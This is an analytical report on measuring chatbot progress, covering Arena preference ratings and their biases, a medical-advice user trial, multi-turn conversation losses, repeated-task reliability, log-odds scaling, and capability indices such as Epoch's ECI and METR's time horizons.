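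Adjusting for style can change which model leads. In the early 2025 copy, a preview of xAI's Grok-3 had the top score of 1,404 but was third after style control. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily fairer, because a longer answer may win by explaining more, and the adjustment then removes some credit the model earned. The effects of style also vary with the task. In August 2025 the operators found that they differed for answers based on web searches, and went back to the plain formula for that ranking while they studied why.

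Arena has since used the same technique on other biases. In one new source of votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation, so Arena added a term for each bias.

Flattery is harder to adjust for because it can't be counted like words. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a post on Arena's blog, comes closest. It examines whether newer models, which seem more emotionally expressive, benefit from this in the ranking. But emotional tone is an unreliable sign of flattery, since a warm answer can still tell users that they are wrong. The incentive to flatter is clear, because the person who asks for an opinion on a poem often wrote it and also casts the vote, but it is unclear how many points flattery adds to a model's score.

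*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and argues that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find answers to typical queries. If this means that votes contain no information about quality, it is too dismissive, given the agreement between voters and expert raters. But it is a reasonable warning about long or consequential tasks, where the voter may never learn whether the advice worked.

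### Private testing and unequal access to data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) reported that some companies had tested many private variants of a model on the site before release and published only the best result. This raises scores even if the variants are equally good.

If a company tested ten equally good variants on Arena with 3,000 votes each and reported only the highest score, luck alone would add about 12 points on average. That is more than the gap between first and second place in November 2026. The estimate is based on the leading model in December 2025, which had about 13,800 votes and a margin of error of 7 points either way. With 3,000 votes, the margin would be about 15 points. If the variants really differ, the company can also pick the one that best suits Arena's voters, and more votes won't remove that advantage.

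Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed proprietary models more often than open ones and retired fewer of them. They estimate that 62.8% of the site's data went to four companies. A company whose model takes part in more contests sees more of visitors' prompts and can train its next model on similar ones. The researchers warn that this leads to models that do well on Arena without being better in general.

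The operators have changed some of their rules. In its leaderboard policy, LMArena (2025) says that it lists only generally available models and that anyone can audit the ranking with the code and the part of the data that it publishes. Since September 2025, a model that a company first tested anonymously has carried a "preliminary" label after release until it has collected enough fresh votes. Fresh votes remove the part of a high score that was due to luck, but companies still benefit from choosing the variant that voters like best, and the policy still allows anonymous testing.

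In July 2025 the operators also began giving more weight to contests that occur rarely. This reduces the influence of frequently shown models on the ratings, but it doesn't give the other companies access to the prompts they never saw.

If all the leading companies now tune their models to Arena's voters, the advantages this gives them over each other largely cancel out. But Arena's ratings would still overstate their lead over models from 2023, whose makers had hardly any Arena data to learn from. Nobody has measured how much of the long-run gain comes from this tuning.

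### Voters who become harder to please

Chen and colleagues used Arena's votes to test the common complaint that chatbots are getting worse. They looked only at "frozen" models, which are either dated versions that companies promise not to change or open models with fixed weights. If voters compare two frozen models in 2023 and again in 2024, any change in the votes must come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

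The sample had 1,260,967 votes on such pairs, and about 17% of them were "both are bad." For the same pair, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs with plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. It also rose on easy English prompts, which is evidence against the explanation that people were simply asking harder questions.

The same voters became harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. (The study identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be a household or an office.) Either people had come to expect more or they had become better at noticing faults, and we can't tell which from the votes.

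Across the whole site, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% were in August 2024, even though the models had improved greatly in that time. Judging progress by users' satisfaction would therefore have missed the improvement.

Preferences between the two answers were steadier. When voters chose one, it was the stronger model's about two-thirds of the time, and this share had no trend in 2024. It had dropped by as much as 9.4 points during 2023, when there were few votes on few models, so the early ratings are less reliable.

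The gap between two models' ratings can shrink when voters become harsher, even if the models and voters' preferences between them stay the same. Chen and colleagues' own ratings count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model. Suppose voters choose one of the answers in 64% of contests, and the stronger model wins two-thirds of those. Its overall score is 61%, a lead of about 75 rating points. If voters chose an answer in only 50% of contests, as they would within eight months on the 2024 trend, and the stronger model still won two-thirds of those, its score would fall to 58% and its lead to about 58 points.

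Arena's later changes could have the opposite effect. Since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of chats with a single model into contests between two, and since May it has counted the votes. These chats have longer, harder prompts and involve more programming. Arena uses only the votes in which the person picks a winner, which would tend to widen the gaps. Arena warned that scores might shift slightly, so even scores from December 2025 and November 2026 aren't perfectly comparable.

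### Forecasts about the ranking

Most forecasting questions about Arena are about which company will lead. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* covered 16 May 2025, and later versions covered 14 November 2025 and 22 May 2026. The first presumably resolved as Google, which led five days after the deadline with a model dated 6 May.

Other sites asked similar questions.

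- In Metaculus' *Will OpenAI's o1 remain the top LLM in all categories*, 80 forecasters gave the model a 60% chance of still leading every category on 30 December 2024.
- The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) put the chance of a Chinese model reaching the top three within a year at 24%.
- In Metaculus' *Will an OpenAI model be ranked #1 overall on the Chatbot Arena* (2025), 83 forecasters gave OpenAI a 35% chance of leading at the end of June 2025.

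Forecasting questions about which company's chatbot will rank first can't show whether chatbots improved faster than expected, however the questions resolve. If every company's models had improved twice as fast, the ranking might have been the same. A forecaster can also correctly predict the leader but be wrong about how good it will be.

Forecasting questions about the rating itself are rare and recent. On the prediction market Polymarket, traders could bet on whether any model would reach various scores by 31 December 2026. In May 2026, a copy of that market, *Chatbot Arena how high will AI score by December 31*, showed an 11% chance of reaching 1,650 and a 10% chance of reaching 1,700. These probabilities are weak evidence because they are almost equal for scores 50 points apart, and traders had bet only a few thousand dollars on each.

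Accrue's *Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score* lists the market for 1,500 at 100%, so traders treat that threshold as passed. The threshold was modest, since the leading model already had 1,491 in December 2025, although that score is from the default ranking and the market uses the ranking without style control. Gemini 4 Carbon's 1,527 is also from the default ranking, so it can't settle the markets for higher thresholds, which stay open until the end of the year.

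Mantic's user-made question, *Any LMArena model breaks 1600 Elo by 2027?*, has a looser rule, because a model has to reach 1,600 only once, even if its rating later drops. New models often start with few votes and wide margins of error, so a lucky first week could be enough. None of these markets has a rule that would correct for the operators adding 50 points to every rating.

Users' votes show that people prefer newer models' answers, by a margin that can be estimated. But nobody seems to have published a forecast in 2023 or 2024 of how large that margin would be by now, so there is no good forecast to compare the votes with. A forecaster today could avoid the problem with the scale by predicting a gap between two models instead of a rating, such as how often the top model of December 2028 will beat the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

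## Do higher test scores bring better results for the people who talk to chatbots?

Users vote on a chatbot's answer when they read it, before they know whether it will help them. A more direct check is to give people a problem, let some of them ask a chatbot, and grade the decisions they reach. An Oxford-led group did this for medical advice, and language models already do well on medical exams.

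### A medical trial with 1,298 people

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read about a medical problem and imagined having it at home. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had led to their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

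The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups could each consult a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no human involved.

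| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

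People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and did worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which means at most 48% of that group succeeded. Across all four groups, 43% of the choices about care were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The scoring probably exaggerates the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, so naming more conditions gave a better chance of being marked correct, and participants named only 1.33 on average. But this can't explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine, because the same rule applied to both.

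### Where the information was lost

Some participants never gave the model all the information it needed. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors ask about them.

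Even when a model named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer didn't include one roughly half the time or more. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were right, little better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes that a user could hardly detect. Two people described almost the same symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

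Exam scores did not predict these failures. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions from medical licensing exams, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered the matching scenario correctly.

Many developers test chatbots on simulated users, which are much cheaper than people, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a language model playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants did. They also varied too little, with either all ten or none choosing the right level of care in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Simulated patients and people named the right conditions in different scenarios.

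All three models were old by the time the trial appeared in February 2026. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but are unsure whether the people using them would benefit. The trial is therefore good evidence that a model can have nearly all the relevant knowledge without helping the person who consults it, but much weaker evidence about the chatbots of late 2026.

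### The same request, one piece at a time

A user's first message is often incomplete, in medicine and elsewhere. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse chatbots perform when users supply the missing details later in the conversation, in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, chose the study as one of its outstanding papers.

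Laban and colleagues took about 600 requests from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One request is a school problem about how long a boy called Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his rate and his target, and the last one adds the melting. A model that answers before the last message will give three hours. The right answer is five hours, because eight snowballs melt every hour and Jay gains only 12.

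Another language model played the user. It had the whole request and revealed at most one piece per turn (a message and its reply), choosing whichever piece suited the conversation. The six tasks were writing code, querying a database, giving commands to other software, solving school mathematics problems, describing a table and summarising documents. The researchers ran each request ten times on each of 15 models.

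On average, the models lost 39% of their score when the request came in pieces. They kept about 95% of their original score when the same pieces came as a list in a single message, so rewording explains little of the loss. Splitting a request in two was enough to cause a large drop, although that test used unusually complicated requests.

In conversation, the more capable models lost about the same share of their scores as most of the weaker ones. Averaged over the six tasks, GPT-4.1 fell from 76 points to 49, and the small model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43 to 25. GPT-4.1 still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 33 points to 24.

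### Less able or less reliable?

Laban and colleagues used the ten runs of each request to separate ability from luck. They called a model's score in its better runs its aptitude:

- aptitude = the 90th percentile of the ten scores
- unreliability = the 90th percentile − the 10th percentile

When the requests came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, averaged 83 points in its better runs and 70 in its worse ones with complete requests. With split requests, it averaged 71 and 20, a drop of 12 points in the better runs and 50 in the worse ones. The aptitude and unreliability percentages measure different things, so they aren't shares of the 39% loss.

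The definitions make lost performance more likely to count as unreliability than as lost aptitude. On four of the six tasks, an answer is either right or wrong, so a model that succeeds in just two of ten runs has the full aptitude of 100 on that request. If its success rate on a request falls from 100% to 20%, its measured aptitude does not change. The finding that models mostly keep their aptitude therefore means that they can still sometimes solve the problem, but a user who asks only once may well get a wrong answer.

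One cause seems to be that models answer too early and then hold on to their mistakes. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by "Acknowledged". On tasks with right-or-wrong answers, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but it also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these results might have changed on a rerun. When the researchers repeated 60 of their edits to single replies, only 43 had the same effect in all three runs. The average gain from removing the replies was only 2.7 points out of 100, and one of the five models got much worse.

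Repeating the user's words helps too. In the first study, GPT-4o scored 59% on four of the tasks when the requests came in pieces. A final message repeating all the pieces raised the score to 77%, still well below the 93% it scored on the original requests. Laban and colleagues advise users whose chat has gone wrong to start a new conversation with all their requirements in one message.

### Has the gap narrowed?

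Laban's group later repeated the test on newer models, from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. With the smaller average loss, a model that scores 90 on complete requests would score about 60 in conversation instead of 55.

The loss may have shrunk by three percentage points instead of six. The original 39% came from comparing split requests with the original wording, but The Decoder describes the new test as a comparison with all the pieces in one message. Measured that way, the old loss would have been about 36%.

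Li and colleagues tested old and new models on the same six kinds of task. They report the loss in points out of 100 rather than as a percentage.

| Model | Points lost when the request came in pieces |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's loss is 29% smaller than GPT-4o's, which suggests progress at OpenAI over about two years. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete requests but not the smallest loss, so the best model on an ordinary test isn't necessarily the best at handling a conversation.

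Comparing a new model's loss with a figure from the older paper would make progress look much greater than it is. GPT-4o lost 28 points in the 2025 experiment but only 19 in this one, presumably because the two groups ran and scored the conversations differently. GPT-5.6 Luna's loss of 13.7 points is about half the older 28, but most of that difference comes from the change of method.

Two other studies suggest the problem isn't permanent. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training largely closed the gap in five small open models, using the models' own answers to fully stated requests as the guide. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a breakdown in communication between user and model, and reports that rewriting the user's messages before they reached the model recovered much of the lost performance.

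Another objection in that second study is that the simulated users were too passive, letting the model's wrong assumptions stand when a real person might correct them, which would make the measured loss too large. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) argue in the conference version of their paper that the measured loss is probably too small, since real users misunderstand terms, give up in frustration or ask for things that can't be done. They also point out that their scoring helped the models by counting the best answer given at any point in the conversation. Bean's trial can't settle whether the measured loss is too large or too small, but it is a good reason not to rely on simulated users to estimate the loss among real ones.

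*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on questions that real patients had asked one after another. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question but 59.0 on later ones, and GPT-4o went from 58.2 to 50.2. The newer model's lead therefore fell from 17.0 points to 8.8. Follow-up questions may be harder, which would explain why both models' scores dropped. Even so, comparing the models only on first questions would have overstated how much better GPT-5 was for a patient who kept asking.

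Giving chatbots a request in pieces can reverse their ranking. In *SCB* (2026), a test of voice chatbots, one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 85.0% of complete requests correctly, and OpenAI's GPT-4o Realtime answered 70.0%. When the requests came in pieces, Gemini scored 55.0% and GPT-4o Realtime 76.6%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which studied models that look up documents before they answer, found that a highly capable model can lose its whole advantage when a question spans several turns.

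The gap has narrowed only slightly. Li and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, so the newest systems may do better.

### Success eight times in a row

A customer-service chatbot handles the same few kinds of request thousands of times, so its operator needs to know how often it will fail. Suppose a chatbot resolves 90% of conversations and each result is independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds in eight conversations in a row is

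0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Someone who uses the chatbot eight times therefore has a 57% chance of at least one failure. For 90% of such users to have no failures, the chatbot would have to succeed in 98.7% of conversations.

*τ-bench* (2024) introduced a benchmark for this kind of repeated success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes its tasks. A simulated customer has an identity, a history and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight. The model must talk to the customer, look up records and make the right changes to an airline's or a shop's database without breaking the company's rules. Testers run each task several times and count how often all the attempts succeed.

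*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25% of the tasks. If the attempts had been independent and every task equally hard, that 25% would have been 2%. It is higher because some tasks are much easier than others. For example, GPT-4o would get almost exactly these results if it always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and about 48% of the time on the rest.

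The 43% in the example above is therefore the worst case for repeated attempts at the same task. If the chatbot always succeeded on 90% of tasks and always failed on the other 10%, it would succeed all eight times on 90% of tasks. But a customer who brings eight different requests, picked at random, would have a 43% chance of success on all of them. The right figure therefore depends on how similar one person's requests are.

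AI systems seem to have improved faster at completing a task repeatedly than at completing it once. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. These tasks are office workflows, so the results apply only loosely to conversation.

| Model | Success in a single attempt | Success in all 20 | Second figure ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 11.8% | 0.25 |
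| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 0.80 |

*SEATauBench* (2026) measures robustness by the ratio in the last column. GPT-6 Astra succeeded only about a quarter more often than GPT-5.2 in a single attempt, but completed four times as many tasks without a single failure. An ordinary score would have missed most of that improvement. In the medical trial, by contrast, users got less benefit than the ordinary scores suggested.

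GPT-6 Astra still fails in more than 40% of attempts, but its results are much more predictable than Kimi K3's, so a company can send the tasks it usually fails to human staff. Kimi K3 would be harder to manage because it completed 94% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts but only 18% of them in all 20.

### ChatGPT's users

ChatGPT can be one of the most widely used products in the world and still be behind OpenAI's plan. In July 2026, The Information reported that ChatGPT was nearing one billion weekly users, about seven months later than OpenAI had planned. In September, OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion.

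Neither fact measures how well ChatGPT converses. A count of weekly users includes both people who got a good answer straight away and people who asked five times and gave up. It also includes people who ask about symptoms and still pick the wrong level of care, as most people using GPT-4o did in Bean's trial. The number can also rise because the service is free, because it reaches new countries, or because people come for a feature such as making pictures.

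Missing the plan doesn't show that conversations were worse than OpenAI expected, either. If Google and Anthropic improve their chatbots as quickly as OpenAI does, some people will choose those instead, and ChatGPT will grow more slowly even though everyone's conversations have improved. A company's plan may also be a target to motivate staff rather than its best guess. As evidence of quality, the user numbers show only that a great many people find ChatGPT worth opening, and they might do so whether its advice is good or just sounds convincing.

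### Did anyone forecast these results?

OpenAI's plan contains the only dated expectation for any of these outcomes, and it is about audience size. Neither Steinhardt's contest nor AI Digest's 2025 survey included a question on whether people would make better decisions with a chatbot's help, or on how much worse a model would perform when a user split a request across messages. Bean and colleagues registered their design and analysis before the trial, but that only set out how to measure the result, without predicting its size.

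Without a forecast, nobody can say whether these results came earlier or later than expected, but the results can still be compared with other baselines. In 2024, chatbot users did no better than people with a search engine. Newer models lose somewhat less performance than older ones when a task is split across several messages. Bean's trial also counts against using models' exam scores to forecast the benefit to patients, because such a forecast would have been badly wrong.

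The closest thing to a forecast about customer service is the phone-banking task in the surveys of AI researchers. The 2022 panel expected machines to handle it as well as human staff by 2027. The newest version of τ-bench has added banking tasks and spoken conversations, according to *SEATauBench*, so it is now close to the survey task. But even a very high score wouldn't show that machines match human staff unless someone also tested bank employees on the same calls.

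## Which measures and baselines can support a claim about speed?

Tests that use customer calls or split requests are too new to show a long trend, so claims about how fast chatbots are improving usually rest on other benchmarks, which cover more models and more years. Most of these report percentages, which can misrepresent the speed of improvement.

### Scores that can't pass 100%

Because no score can pass 100%, yearly gains must eventually shrink even if a chatbot keeps improving at the same pace. Suppose its score rises from 50% to 75% in one year, a gain of 25 points, and from 90% to 96.4% in another, a gain of only 6.4. The odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, triple both times, from 1 to 3 and from 9 to 27.

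The log-odds scale turns equal multiplications of the odds into equal steps. If *p* is the share of right answers, then

log-odds = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

If an invented chatbot starts with a score of 50% and its odds triple every year, its score rises to 75%, then 90%, then 96.4%. Its log-odds rise by 1.1 each year, from 0 to 1.1, 2.2 and 3.3.

| Year | Right answers per wrong one | Score | Gain in points |
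|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9 | 10% | – |
| 2 | 1/3 | 25% | 15 |
| 3 | 1 | 50% | 25 |
| 4 | 3 | 75% | 25 |
| 5 | 9 | 90% | 15 |
| 6 | 27 | 96.4% | 6.4 |
| 7 | 81 | 98.8% | 2.4 |

Judging by the scores, progress seemed to be accelerating after the third year and to have nearly stopped after the seventh, but its pace on the log-odds scale never changed. A flattening curve is therefore not enough to show that progress has slowed.

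The choice of scale also matters for real scores. The records on MATH and MMLU both rose by about 19 points between June 2022 and June 2023, but the odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 2.3 on MATH and 3.1 on MMLU. Correcting for guessing raises the MMLU factor to 3.5. This uses a formula that Epoch AI applies to another benchmark, which subtracts the guessing rate and rescales the remainder so that a perfect score is still 100%.

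Log-odds are a convention, and equal steps in log-odds needn't be equally useful. In the first example, the rise from 50% to 75% halves the number of wrong answers, while the rise from 90% to 96.4% cuts it by 64%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid errors could reasonably call the second rise larger.

Log-odds don't make a saturated benchmark informative either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that mathematics benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the current version has 43 problems, so 98% means about one failure. A second failure would lower the log-odds by 0.7, whereas one more failure near a score of 50% would lower them by only 0.1. A perfect score would make them infinite. The benchmark can't show whether the next model is slightly better or far better, so it can't show whether progress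 is slowing.

### How a scoring rule can turn steady gains into a jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues described abilities that small models lacked and larger ones suddenly had, such as arithmetic with several digits. If abilities appear without warning, extending a trend can't predict them. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from scoring rules that gave no credit for an almost correct answer. When the researchers gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, scores rose smoothly with model size.

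For example, suppose an answer has ten digits, a model has the same chance of getting each one right, and the scoring rule accepts only a fully correct answer. The chance of success is the chance for one digit raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
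| 100% | 100% |

Scores in the first column rise by ten points at every step, while those in the second stay near zero and then rise sharply. Most of that jump disappears on the log-odds scale, where consecutive scores among the first five differ by 1.4 to 1.8. But the first two models would probably score zero on a 100-question test, and zero has no log-odds, so neither scale would show the early progress.

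Schaeffer and colleagues' reply weakens the claim that the models changed suddenly, but a jump can still be real for users, who can't use a bank account number with one wrong digit. Partial credit is therefore better for tracking how a model develops, and all-or-nothing scoring for finding when it becomes useful. MATH gives no partial credit either, so part of the leap that surprised forecasters in 2022 may have been a steadier improvement in the individual steps.

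The commentator Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Because it has no pass mark, it can record small gains that an all-or-nothing test misses. However, a base model has not yet had the training that turns it into a chatbot, so its perplexity is only indirect evidence about conversation.

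### One scale for benchmarks of different difficulty

Because single benchmarks saturate so quickly, the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many of them to cover a longer period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which starts from this equation for the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>))

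*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α determines how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) keeps the result between 0% and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. The equation has the same form as Arena's formula for users' votes, with a benchmark in place of the rival chatbot. The log-odds of a score rise linearly with capability.

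Ho and colleagues rate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. They fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. The equation predicts scores on WinoGrande of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 4, the models would score 6% and 80%. The same difference in capability can therefore produce a gap of 10 points on one test and 74 on another.

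A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best reproduce all the recorded scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that share no benchmark can still go on one scale if other models share benchmarks with each of them. The method treats capability as a single number, although Claude models do better than it predicts on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

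Epoch AI scales its published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 125.8, and its page on GPT-6 Astra from September 2026 lists that model at 167. The rise of 41 points in three and a half years is about twice the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The exact rise is uncertain, mainly because GPT-4's score has an interval of about 115 to 133, which would allow a rise of 34 to 52 points. The September 2026 edition puts GPT-4 at 126.2, with a narrower interval of 121 to 130.

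Epoch AI found that the index's pace almost doubled, from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to 15 afterwards. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for its date is March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI didn't compare the two straight lines it fitted with a smoothly accelerating curve in this analysis, so the change may have been more gradual than the lines suggest.

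Ho and colleagues found almost the same break, with growth 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. But when they tried their method on simulated data with steady progress, they still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average, so their result alone would be weak evidence. The case is stronger because a single straight line also did worse in Epoch AI's later comparison of curves, though the two analyses rely on many of the same benchmark scores and so are not independent.

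Progress has roughly kept to the faster pace since then. From models released up to June 2026, Epoch AI projected a score of 165.3 for 3 September 2026, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 was in line with that forecast. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the prediction from the trend before Astra. That trend gives 168.0 for 12 November, with an interval from 164.5 to 174.1, so the new record is just inside the upper limit.

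One high score isn't enough to show a second acceleration. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of estimating the index and its uncertainty, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. The title of a post by Tim H (2026), *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, names a weakness that would matter most for the best models. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so a statistician may have to replace it with a slightly lower one. Replacing it with 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, but 99.9% gives 6.9. The safest check on Claude Fable 5.2's lead is to recalculate every model's score with one method.

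### How the starting date changes METR's trend

Time horizons avoid one problem with percentages, the ceiling of 100%. To find a model's 50% horizon, METR fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published three doubling times for the horizon, all from one table. The last column below extends each trend by a year, starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes.

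| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

A model with a 40-hour horizon at the end of that year would be far ahead of the longest trend, slightly ahead of the middle one and far behind the shortest. Each comparison would be correct for its baseline. The long window is better for judging whether recent years are unusual, and the short one is better for estimating the current pace. But the short window contains fewer models, so one strong or weak release can change the estimate a lot. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 and no range for the one since 2024. Forecasters can avoid picking a convenient window by choosing the window before the results come in.

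Changing the tasks can change the trend, even for the same period. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, though the two estimates also used slightly different selections of models. The models themselves had not changed, but the new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new set is an improvement but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

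The longest horizons are unreliable because METR has few tasks long enough to measure them. The revised set has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, but METR measured how long people took on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon runs from under 3 hours to over 12. The problem gets worse as models improve, because a model that succeeds at nearly every task has too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%. The original tasks ran from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), so a horizon beyond 16 hours depends largely on the shape of the fitted curve.

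By April 2026 the measured horizon had reached roughly 17 hours. METR flags measurements above 16 hours as less reliable, as Globaia notes in its summary of the data. A 17-hour horizon is good evidence that the model can do much longer software tasks than its predecessors. But it can't show whether the doubling time has since changed from three months to four, because that difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the measurement.

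### When two scores can't be compared

Leaked answers, faulty questions, new tasks and different software around the model can each change a benchmark score without any change in the model's ability.

Leaks happen when test questions and their answers end up in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems by itself and has memorised the answers to 10% of the test. It scores 64%. If the next model is no better but has memorised 30%, it scores 72%, an apparent gain of 8 points. SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test in AI Digest's 2025 survey, has had such leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an OpenAI audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

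Faulty questions can instead lower scores. The same audit examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject some correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model could repair all the software correctly and still score only 84%. AI Digest's respondents had forecast 88%, so the faulty tests may explain part of their forecast error.

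Correcting a benchmark's faults improves it but means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Epoch AI's revision of FrontierMath in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems across the whole benchmark. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on Tier 4 was about 5% in July 2025, on the original 50 problems. The 98% score from September 2026 is on the corrected set of 43. The revision can't explain such a large improvement. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible, leaving them out would have raised the old score only to about 9%.

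Smaller changes are harder to interpret, and a new test can keep a familiar name. The best score on OSWorld was 72.6% at the end of 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported the same score for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. The new version seems to be harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored only 65.7% on it. The matching scores are therefore not good evidence that there was no progress in those nine months.

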